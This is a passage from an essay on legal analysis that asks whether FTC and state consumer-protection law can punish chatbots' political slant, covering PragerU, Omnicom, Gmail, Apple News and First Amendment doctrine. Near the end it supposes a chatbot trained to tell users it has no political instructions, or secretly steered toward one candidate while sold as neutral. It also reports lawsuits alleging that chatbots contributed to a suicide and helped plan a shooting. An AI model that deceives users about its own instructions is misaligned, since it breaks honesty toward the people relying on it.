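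The FTC could reply that everyone knows a newspaper has editors with opinions, while many people think of a chatbot as a tool, like a calculator. But it would again need evidence of what users believe.

### Prager University and YouTube's talk of free expression

The leading court decision came from a conservative complaint by Prager University, or PragerU, a nonprofit that publishes educational videos and is not a university. YouTube made some of its videos unavailable in Restricted Mode, an optional setting that screens out potentially mature content on subjects such as drugs, sex and violence. Only 1.5% to 2% of users have the setting on, according to a legal blog's account, *Prager Univ. v. Google LLC* (2020). Software screens out some videos based on their title, language and other signals, and people screen out others. PragerU claimed that YouTube was discriminating against its conservative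 views after telling the public that it supported free expression.

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected the claim in February 2020. McKeown (2020), in *Prager University v. Google*, affirmed the dismissal of both parts of the suit. The first part alleged a violation of the First Amendment and failed because YouTube is a private company. The second alleged false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets businesses sue over misleading advertisements. PragerU pointed to three kinds of statement, and the court found a different fault with each:

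- **Terms of service and content guidelines.** The court held that these were not advertising. YouTube had not published them "for a promotional purpose", as Frankfurt Kurnit explains.
- **The notice that a video was unavailable in Restricted Mode.** An implied claim must be specific and must reach and deceive a significant number of people. The law firm Proskauer reports that the court found no such claim in a message saying only that a viewer could not watch a video in this setting.
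- **General statements about free speech.** The court called these "braggadocio" and treated them as opinion, which the Lanham Act does not cover.

Other plaintiffs, with opposite politics, then lost on similar claims. An antifeminist whose videos YouTube had classed as hate speech sued over statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice". A federal court in California rejected his claim in May 2020, according to *another case says Google's "free speech" statements are puffery* (2020). A group of LGBTQ creators also accused YouTube of false advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed their case because the PragerU decision bound her.

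An official suing a chatbot developer could get around part of the PragerU decision. The Lanham Act covers only statements made in "commercial advertising or promotion", whereas Section 5 covers any deceptive practice in trade. The FTC can therefore treat terms of service as promises even if they aren't advertisements. The court also treated YouTube's free speech statements as puffery, which is a bigger obstacle because puffery is a defence under Section 5 too. Users can't tell from "Everyone deserves to have a voice" which videos YouTube will remove, so the statement is as vague as "thinking partner".

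The PragerU case ended before either side had to produce evidence, so the court never examined how YouTube's software treated conservative videos. The false advertising claim would have failed even with proof of bias, because the court found that YouTube had made no promise that such bias would break.

### The FTC's inquiry into "tech censorship"

The FTC changed its attitude after Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. On February 20 it opened a public inquiry into how technology platforms restrict users because of what they say or whom they support. In its announcement, the FTC described this as censorship that was "not just un-American" but "potentially illegal". It asked people how platforms had shut them out, whether they could appeal, and what they thought the platforms' motives were. According to the law firm McCarter & English, the agency did not say which laws the platforms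 might have broken.

Gilman (2025) points out in *Antitrust at the Agencies* that an inquiry of this kind is not a law-enforcement investigation. It can still supply material for one. The inquiry drew more than 3,000 comments, and Ferguson later cited one, from two Republican campaign committees, in his letter to Google about Gmail.

The inquiry's first lawsuit may be against YouTube. The FTC had been investigating the company since 2025 and by late August 2026 was in the final stages of preparing a possible case, according to *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Investigators were asking whether YouTube's rules led people to sign up believing they could post certain content, and whether YouTube then removed that content or suspended them. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," Ferguson said that month, without naming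 a company.

This is a better theory than the one in the Fox petition because the alleged promise is a written rule, but how well it works depends on the rule. If YouTube's policy expressly allowed videos about vaccine side effects and YouTube removed them for covering that subject, an official could prove the mismatch from the policy and the removal notice. If the policy banned "misinformation", the official would first have to decide whether each video was misinformation, which brings back Muris's problem. The leaks do not show which kind of case this is, because Bloomberg's sources did not identify any specific rules, according to Tubefilter's *A rumored FTC complaint would accuse YouTube of misrepresenting its content moderation* (2026).

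YouTube would have other defences. Courts have often compared a platform's removal decisions to a newspaper's editorial judgements, and Section 230 has protected many of those decisions, though it is unlikely to cover YouTube's own statements. Some of the FTC's career staff have privately disagreed with bringing the case, according to the same report. The agency did not appear to have filed the case by early December 2026.

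### The conditions on Omnicom's merger

The FTC has so far had more success with a political complaint based on antitrust law rather than consumer deception. Omnicom, a global advertising agency, wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. In June 2025 the FTC alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on decisions not to advertise on certain websites and apps. It argued that the merger would violate antitrust law by making such coordination easier.

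Omnicom settled under a proposed order that barred it from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics and required it to cooperate with FTC investigations, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The final order, which the agency approved on September 26, 2025, lets Omnicom avoid a publisher for political reasons only "at the express and individualized direction" of a client (FTC, 2025). The agency also appointed a monitor to check that the company complies, according to the FTC's case page.

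The final order also appears to go further than the first version by extending the ban to viewpoints about the "veracity of news reporting", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. An agency could therefore break the order by keeping a client's advertisements off sites the agency considers unreliable, unless the client has asked it to. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites' reliability, has sued the FTC.

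No judge decided whether avoiding a publisher because of its politics breaks the law. The FTC's competition theory may have been sound, since rivals that agree to boycott a business can violate antitrust law whatever their reasons. But the order also restricts choices that Omnicom makes alone, which is harder to justify as a remedy for coordination. The company accepted the order so that it could complete a $13.5 billion deal without a legal fight.

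### Ferguson's letters about Gmail and Apple News

Ferguson has also used an easier method, publishing a letter to a chief executive. In August 2025 he told Sundar Pichai of Google that Gmail's spam filters might violate Section 5 by blocking Republican messages while letting similar Democratic ones through. The letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), alleged both deception and unfairness and warned that such conduct could lead to an investigation.

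Most of the letter's evidence came from the Republican side. It relied on a New York Post article, which cited a memo by Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose clients include the National Republican Senatorial Committee, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The comment Ferguson cited from the FTC's inquiry came partly from the same committee. He also mentioned a lawsuit by the Republican National Committee (RNC) and a leaked video of Google executives upset about Donald Trump's election in 2016. The complaint may still have been right. According to the Post, Google's support staff had acknowledged that Gmail was flagging links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, as suspicious.

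A North Carolina State University study, which the RNC cited in its suit, found that Gmail sent about 68% of Republican campaign emails to spam but only 8% of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. Political bias could explain the gap, but so could one party's campaigns sending more mail to people who had never asked for it and who then marked it as spam. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right. An official who finds an unequal result in a chatbot's answers faces the same difficulty.

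The letter's main legal weakness is that it does not quote any promise by Google. Ferguson wrote instead that consumers "expect" to hear from their chosen candidates. Google came closer to a promise when it defended itself by saying that its filters "apply equally" to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*. This is a factual claim that an official could test against Google's records. Google made it to answer an accusation, not to attract customers, but if it told Gmail users the same thing, the FTC would have the representation that the letter lacks.

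The RNC's own suit failed in January 2026. It had accused Google of diverting its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022, and had sued under several California laws, including the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld the lower court's dismissal of those claims in an unpublished decision, which does not set a precedent. One of its reasons was that Google is not a "common carrier", a business such as an airline that must serve everyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). The decision helps Google only modestly against the FTC, because the RNC complained as a sender of emails and does not use Gmail, so the case did not test whether Google had misled Gmail users. The FTC does not appear to have taken any further public step over the filters.

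In February 2026 Ferguson wrote a similar letter to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, about the Apple News app. The complaint came from MRC Free Speech America (2026), the group behind the Missouri dispute. It had counted more than 620 stories that Apple News featured in January from left-leaning outlets and from outlets that the ratings company AllSides places in the centre, and it alleged a "blackout" of right-leaning ones. Because the total combines the left with the centre, and includes the Associated Press and Bloomberg, it cannot show how far Apple News leaned left. The alleged absence of right-leaning outlets is the more serious finding, but it still would not show whether Apple's editors were excluding outlets for their politics or for another reason, such as their record of accuracy.

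Ferguson conceded that the FTC is not the "speech police" and cannot make Apple curate news to suit any ideology, as Frankfurt Kurnit reports. He argued that political favouritism in a news feed might nevertheless break the law in any of three situations, which the FTC set out in its announcement:

1. It contradicts the company's terms of service.
2. It goes against what consumers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it is a material omission.
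3. It meets the ordinary test for unfairness.

The first theory is ordinary deception law, but the letter does not cite any term that Apple might have broken, according to an Ars Technica report, *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart*. The second closely resembles the argument about undisclosed steering that the FTC made about chatbots less than five months later. In both, officials infer a promise of neutrality from users' expectations and then treat a failure to disclose steering as a breach of that promise. Under the third, injury would be hard to show, as it would be in a case over a chatbot's opinions.

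Truth on the Market's *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026) describes the Apple letter's reasoning as a theory that "Doesn't Quite Land". The FTC does not appear to have opened a public case, so Apple has not had to contest the theory, and neither letter has resolved the legal question.

### Missouri's rule on platform algorithms

In May 2025, two months before he wrote to the chatbot companies, Andrew Bailey made a more ambitious attempt to use Missouri's UDAP law, this time against social media platforms. He announced a rule that would make it an unfair or deceptive practice to run a large platform without letting users choose somebody else's content moderation. According to the Missouri Attorney General, a platform could comply by meeting conditions that included showing users a choice screen when they open an account and at least every six months afterwards. The rule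 would apply to platforms with at least 50 million active users in the United States, according to the Attorney General's *Fiscal Note*.

Unlike the complaints about Fox and YouTube, this rule does not depend on any promise. A platform that told every user plainly that it moderates posts itself, and explained how, would mislead no one but would still break the rule. The rule's stated purpose, as quoted by the law firm Hunton, is to stop dominant companies from exercising "monopoly control over content moderation". Bailey was using a consumer statute to carry out a competition policy, or perhaps a speech policy. If the approach survived in court, an attorney general could use it to dictate how chatbots work, for example by requiring developers to let users choose another company's fine-tuning for political questions.

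Bailey claimed that the rule followed a roadmap in the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, though platforms read that decision as protecting their choices about what to display. Kelley Drye's *Missouri Attorney General Introduces New Rule* describes the rule as already codified, but the state's fiscal note lists it as proposed, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market group, commented on it as a proposal in July 2025. Missouri does not appear to have adopted the rule since.

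### Promises that an official can check

The FTC has had much more success against AI companies that made specific claims about performance. Before he became chairman, Ferguson voted as a commissioner for the case against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". Under him, the agency acted against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Techdirt reports that the FTC ordered the company to stop making claims it could not substantiate.

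Neither case required anyone to take a political position. An official can test a detector like Workado's by giving it a thousand texts written by people and a thousand written by models, then counting its mistakes. The table applies the same approach to the other disputes.

| The claim | What an official would have to do to test it |
|---|---|
| "Fair and Balanced" | Judge whether the channel's coverage was fair |
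| "Everyone deserves to have a voice" | Nothing would settle it, since it describes a belief |
| A rule that allows a certain kind of video | Compare the rule with the platform's reasons for removing such videos |
| Spam filters "apply equally" to all parties | Inspect the filters and send matched emails through them |
| A "robot lawyer" comparable to a human one | Compare its work with that of lawyers on the same tasks |

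"Politically neutral" falls between the first row and the fourth, depending on whether the developer has said what it means by the phrase.

The FTC may not act even when a platform appears to have broken a specific promise. Georgetown Law (2020) filed a complaint with the agency arguing that YouTube had deceived users by leaving up violent videos that its own rules banned. Its example was footage of a murder that stayed on the site for nearly five years despite repeated reports on behalf of the victim's father. The complaint identified a written rule and a clear breach, yet no FTC case appears to have followed. If the agency did let that complaint about removing too little lapse, it would be awkward for it to sue YouTube now for removing too much, though both cases would rest on the principle that a platform must follow its published rules.

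DoNotPay and Workado also settled, so their cases did not produce court rulings either. But the FTC could probably have proved its case against them if they had refused to settle. In *Kraft* and the Agora Financial case, courts had already upheld findings of deception or found false advertising where a company's factual claims did not match its product. There is no comparable decision about a political slogan, and the PragerU ruling supports the opposite conclusion.

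Officials can sometimes get a result without a specific promise to enforce. Omnicom accepted lasting limits on how it deals with publishers' politics, although the FTC never accused it of breaking a promise. The agency's power over the company's merger explains this better than the strength of its views on political boycotts. Ferguson's letters about Gmail and Apple News were not part of any merger review, and neither Google nor Apple has publicly settled. A chatbot developer that needed the FTC's approval for a large acquisition would face the same kind of pressure, even if it had never promised its users neutrality.

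## Whether chatbot answers are protected speech

When Timothy Muris turned down the petition against Fox, nobody doubted that the channel's reports were speech. The legal status of a chatbot's answers is less certain, because no reporter or editor wrote them. If they do count as speech, a developer could resist an attorney general who wants to punish an unflattering ranking of presidents with an argument in four steps:

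1. The First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech.
2. A ranking of presidents is political opinion, which has the strongest protection of all.
3. A penalty for ranking Donald Trump last, but not for ranking him first, is viewpoint discrimination.
4. Courts almost always strike down such penalties.

Courts have largely settled the law behind steps 2 to 4, although it has limits. But no American court appears to have given a final ruling on step 1.

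The best-known case for protection is a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson. They accept that a program has no constitutional rights of its own, but argue that the First Amendment covers its output because of the rights of the people involved, including the developers who build it, the users who read its answers and the users who express themselves through it. They think the users' rights probably matter more than the developers'.

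### The developer's editorial judgment

The developer's claim relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and its supporters believed the platforms were skewed against conservatives. The Court reasoned that a platform creates an expressive product when it chooses and ranks posts by its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. It added that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Andrew Bailey, who had filed a brief in the case for Missouri and other states, would meet the same objection if he said he was correcting a slant in chatbots.

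The decision is narrower than this reasoning suggests. Without striking down either law, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked only at the best-known feeds, such as Facebook's, and not at everything the laws covered. The Court also discussed platforms that arrange other people's writing, whereas a chatbot composes its own text.

Developers make choices that resemble a platform's content standards. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, points to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to produce erotica or gore and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that a newly trained model is of little use until its developer teaches it how to converse and which answers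 people prefer. They say every stage of that work involves human judgement.

They also cite *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, a 2014 case in which pro-democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their writing about China out of its results. A federal judge dismissed the suit, holding that the First Amendment protected Baidu's judgement about what to show, even if that judgement was political. The activists had not accused Baidu of misleading users about how it chose results, so the ruling does not settle whether a search engine may do so.

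Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but doubted that its reasoning would cover every algorithm. In her concurrence, reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she described a platform whose staff decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects that choice even if software does nearly all the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett* notes that she also asked about a company that lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful". Her doubts matter because, as EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out, the majority needed her vote.

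Barrett's examples correspond closely to the possible causes of a slanted answer. If Google's staff had instructed Gemini to put Trump last, the ranking would have reflected their choice, and Google could claim it as its own expression. If the ranking came from patterns in the training data that nobody at Google had noticed, the company would have a much weaker claim to have expressed anything about Trump.

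The FTC wants to act against deliberate steering, but that is where a developer has the strongest claim to editorial judgement. The claim is weakest when the slant is accidental, and the FTC's theory of deception hardly applies in those cases.

### The user's right to read and to speak

A reader can have a First Amendment right to receive something even if its source has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. At a panel for congressional staff held by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case, said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though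 Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

This ground avoids Barrett's difficulty because it does not depend on whether anyone at the company chose the words. Without it, the government might be able to dictate what chatbots tell people about contested subjects. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Such a rule would restrict what millions of people could read, regardless of how the model produced its answers.

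The reader's interest also gives some support to deception law. A user who wants a progressive chatbot has a right to read its answers, but she gains nothing from a developer's false statement that it is neutral. If an official makes the developer withdraw that statement, she can still read every answer and judge them better.

Users also help write a chatbot's answers when they give it instructions, supply their own material, reject drafts and ask for changes. Two federal courts have protected political speech that people made with AI, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (California, 2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (Hawaii, 2026), both challenges to state laws on political deepfakes. In such cases a person has decided to publish something and uses AI as a tool to make it. The researchers who typed one question about presidents and antisemitism contributed much less to the answer, so an argument based on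 users' speech would give little protection to the rankings in the Missouri dispute.

The table estimates how well each ground fits some typical answers.

| How the answer came about | Developer's editorial judgment | User's right to receive | User's own expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff instruct the model to rank a president last | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| The ranking is a by-product of the training data | Doubtful | Strong | Weak |
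| The model invents a quotation | Weak | Weaker, though falsehood alone does not remove protection | Weak |
| A user has the model turn her notes into a satirical speech | Doubtful | Strong | Strong |

### Whether speech needs a human author

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejects this approach in his 2024 article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the model has no rights and its developers built it to write almost anything, without knowing what it will write. His main concern is that laws against dangerous AI would fail if courts treated every output as speech. His argument about authorship applies to criticism of a president as well as to instructions for making a biological weapon, though penalising the criticism is very different from banning the instructions.

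Megan Garcia made a similar argument in the most important case so far. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that speakers must intend to convey a message. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes her argument that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". The company replied that its chatbots produce pure speech, which requires no proof of an intended message.

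The company had the stronger argument here. Garcia relied on *Texas v. Johnson*, a 1989 flag-burning case in which the Court had to decide whether a physical act was expressive. Courts do not normally apply that test to written words. But her more basic point, that somebody must be speaking, does not depend on that case.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit, which included claims for product liability and wrongful death, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Part of her reason was that the companies had likened Character.AI to video games and social media without explaining why the similarities mattered, according to The Verge's *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?*. But she accepted that Character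 Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights.

Officials could cite Conway's order, but it would carry little weight. Her refusal to protect the output applied only "at this stage", as Bambauer emphasises in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. No higher court reviewed the order, because a company generally has no automatic right to appeal when a court refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

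The Supreme Court's main precedent on new media is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. Games are protected even though they are interactive and sold for profit, so those traits should not count against chatbots either. Techdirt complains that the FTC's proposal ignores both *Brown* and *Moody*. *Brown* does not resolve the problem of authorship, because people write a game's dialogue and design its scenes, while a chatbot may produce a sentence that nobody at the company has ever read.

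Courts now face the same problem in libel cases. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements that he says its AI tools made about him. On July 24, 2026, Google failed to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The First Amendment generally requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A language model lacks the kind of state of mind this rule assumes. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to use a chatbot's alleged disclosures about its maker as proof.

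The Starbuck ruling does not help an official who dislikes a chatbot's ranking, because the case concerned libel, an old exception to the First Amendment for false factual claims about a person. A court can hold Google responsible for a criminal record that Gemini invented without accepting that a state may punish the company when Gemini gives an opinion of a president.

OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for her might depend on the practical help ChatGPT gave, which would make it of little use in a case about political opinions.

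Officials could also avoid the authorship question by regulating how developers train models and arguing that training is conduct rather than speech. This argument has some merit. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the NetCaucus panel that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive but much of it is not. Removing duplicate pages from a training set or securing a server, for example, communicates nothing. But an attorney general who objects to the training only because of what the model then writes about Trump is regulating the model's output. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers AI may give.

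Courts should probably protect political answers, mainly because of the people who read them. Without that protection, a state could in principle ban chatbots from criticising its governor, and the Supreme Court seems very unlikely to accept such a ban merely because a machine composed the criticism. This is a prediction, though, and Barrett's questions show that at least one justice would want to know a good deal about how the answers were produced.

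### Conversion therapy and the power of a label

If the answers are speech, officials can't avoid the First Amendment by calling a penalty "consumer protection". The Supreme Court's most recent decision on such labels involved talk therapy. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who offers only talk therapy, challenged the ban. The lower courts treated it as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they asked only whether the state had a rational basis for it.

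On March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court held 8–1 that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, as applied to Chiles's conversations with clients, regulated speech based on viewpoint. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the ban let a counsellor affirm a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail.

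*Chiles* would help a developer challenge the use of UDAP laws, which appear neutral toward opinions as written. In that case, the Court considered how Colorado's ban affected one counsellor's conversations, not what the state called the ban. Missouri's UDAP statute bans deception in selling merchandise and does not mention presidents. But if Missouri used it against chatbots that ranked Trump last and not against the two that ranked him first, a developer could argue that the law, as applied, allowed one opinion and punished the other.

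The comparison has limits. Colorado's ban targeted what counsellors told their clients, while a genuine deception case concerns what a company tells its customers about a product. Chiles was also a person choosing her own words. A court that accepted Salib's view of authorship would not reach the question of whether Missouri had discriminated by viewpoint.

A rule that punished hidden slant in either direction would be easier to defend than Missouri's letters. Justice Elena Kagan, in a concurrence joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, seemed to leave room for laws that regulate a subject without taking sides on it, according to The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*. A requirement that every chatbot give balanced political answers might avoid viewpoint discrimination, but it would still regulate answers by their content. Officials would also have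 to decide what counts as balance, which they may not do under *Moody*.

Such rules do almost always fail when they penalize opinions, but the law on false statements is more complicated. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a state cannot ban a statement merely because it is untrue. But the Court has long allowed governments to punish fraud and libel, and MTSU's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes that both exceptions appear in the *Chiles* opinion. An official who can prove that a developer lied to sell a product is much more likely to win than one who objects to a chatbot's answer.

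### The free speech comments on the FTC's proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF made the broadest free speech argument against the FTC's proposal in their comment. They compare it to a policy requiring any newspaper that hid its ideology to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. They also warn that a later Commission could use the FTC's theory against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccine safety. Announcing the comment for EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

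The three groups' best evidence of viewpoint discrimination is the proposal's one-sided choice of examples, such as "so-called 'equity'", and its reliance on an executive order about federal purchasing. That order lists critical race theory and systemic racism among objectionable ideas. The groups accept that the government may have wide freedom to choose which models it buys, but argue that it can't use Section 5 to impose the same preferences on everybody else's chatbots.

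Two of their other arguments go too far. They contend that even a politically neutral standard of accuracy would discriminate by viewpoint, but that is hard to accept for a rule about, say, the dates on which Congress passed certain laws. They also call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. No developer would need the FTC's permission to publish an answer, so this argument depends on how far the threat of an investigation would frighten companies into changing their models.

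The ACLU is more cautious, saying that developing a model "sometimes" involves expressive decisions and that applying UDAP laws to those decisions raises significant constitutional concerns. It is mainly defending state civil rights laws. It argues that using a model to decide who gets a job or a loan is conduct, so a state may forbid discrimination in those decisions without restricting anyone's speech. The FTC had argued that such laws restrict truthful speech, and the Cato Institute agrees that state AI laws raise free speech problems.

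Groups that favour free markets also objected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that promotes free enterprise and limited government, told the FTC that the proposal would violate the First Amendment. *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, relies on *Moody* to argue that model outputs are protected expression. FIRE does not appear to have filed a comment, but its brief in the Garcia case leaves little doubt that it regards chatbot output as speech.

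The ACLU and the three groups want the FTC to abandon the proposal, while TechFreedom says the FTC could fix it by following its own 1983 test for deception. In its full comment, TechFreedom (2026) explains that the FTC has mostly avoided First Amendment problems by limiting itself to commercial speech. On this view, the agency can stay within the Constitution by regulating the claims companies make to sell their chatbots, but not the answers chatbots give to users.

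### Punishing the sales claim and leaving the opinion alone

The FTC can reply that it is punishing a false sales claim, not an opinion. BCLP similarly reads the proposal as asking for disclosure of steering, not prohibiting it. If so, all four steps of the developer's argument would be irrelevant, because a false sales claim is unprotected even if every answer the product gives is protected speech.

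The reply is sound when the company has made a definite promise. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that misdescribes its product and hides the real design. If a company advertises a chatbot as "politically neutral" but secretly instructs it to favour one candidate, an official can ask a court to stop the advertisement. The company may keep the instruction and every answer that results from it, as long as it stops calling the chatbot neutral.

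The reply becomes much weaker when the FTC infers the promise from the sale of a general-purpose chatbot alone. The developer cannot withdraw that promise while still selling the chatbot, so it must either change the answers or attach a warning about its own ideology, and both affect the speech itself. The three groups object that this turns a rule about truthful advertising into a "design mandate" for expressive products. The objection would also apply to a consent order that required a company to retrain its model, even if the case had begun with a false advertisement.

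Officials must also apply a valid rule even-handedly. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a government may ban libel but may not ban only libel that criticises the government. By the same reasoning, a state may punish false claims that a chatbot is neutral, but it may not punish only the claims made about chatbots that criticise Trump. Missouri would struggle to show either that it was targeting a false claim or that it was acting even-handedly, because James Lawson's letter to Microsoft quoted no sales claim and the state wrote to none of the companies whose chatbots had put Trump first.

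## Marketing claims and required disclosures

Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as "unbiased" on its website, and the chatbot later tells a user that a Senate candidate has a poor record on crime. Courts apply different tests to the advertising claim, which the company wrote to sell subscriptions, and the chatbot's answer, which is political commentary that the user asked for.

### The tests for commercial speech

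The main test comes from a dispute about electricity. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban after the shortage eased, and one of the companies sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set out four steps for judging a restriction on commercial speech:

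1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than necessary.

Saving energy was a substantial interest and the ban directly served it, but New York lost at the fourth step because the ban also stopped Central Hudson from promoting efficient products such as heat pumps.

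The first step matters most for a chatbot advertisement. The Court saw "no constitutional objection" to suppressing commercial messages that do not inform the public accurately, so an official who proves that "unbiased" misleads customers can skip the other three steps. Without that proof, the First Amendment protects the advertisement, and a wish to discourage chatbots whose politics the official dislikes would not justify restricting it.

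Some advertisements also discuss public affairs. Youngs Drug Products wanted to mail unsolicited pamphlets that promoted its contraceptives but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court classed the pamphlets as commercial speech for three reasons taken together: they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the company had an economic motive. A company therefore can't turn an advertisement into political speech by adding a paragraph about a public issue. Youngs still won the case, partly because the government may not suppress advertising merely for offending some people.

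The table applies the three *Bolger* factors to three texts that a chatbot company might produce.

| Text | Advertisement? | About a specific product? | Economic motive? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant is unbiased", on a sales page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commercial speech |
| A published model policy that promises neutrality | Doubtful | Yes | Partly | Depends on the sentence |
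| An answer about a candidate | No | No | Only as a newspaper has one | Not commercial speech |

Charging for a chatbot's answers does not by itself make them commercial speech, since newspapers and books are also sold. But answers about the chatbot itself may be commercial speech. Suppose a customer asks whether the chatbot has any political instructions, and the company has trained it to say it has none. That reply describes the product and helps sell it, so a court could reasonably treat it as marketing.

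The published policy is the hardest of the three to classify. The ACLU (2026) treats OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of editorial decisions, but customers may also read such a document as a description of what they are buying. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case about social media rules, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech. But it held that the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are "different in character and kind".

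The same distinction between fact and opinion applies within a model policy. "We do not instruct the model to favour any party" is a factual description of the product, which an official could challenge if it were false, whereas "A fair assistant should present the strongest case for each side" is the company's opinion about political debate.

### Claims that an official can check

Officials can often prove an advertisement false without judging anybody's politics. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In independent testing, the tool was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025).

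Outside politics, even a claim that software is "unbiased" can be testable. The FTC (2025) says it has required companies to substantiate their claims about AI bias, among other subjects. A tester can check facial recognition software, for example, by counting how often it misidentifies people from each ethnic group, but there is no agreed measure of this kind for political bias.

A developer can still make political claims that are specific enough to check.

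| Claim | What the official would examine | Must the official judge political answers? |
|---|---|---|
| "No political instructions in the system prompt" | Every version of the system prompt | No |
| "Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rated its answers" | Recruitment records | No |
| "It never endorses a candidate" | Answers to many questions about elections | Only to see whether they contain an endorsement |
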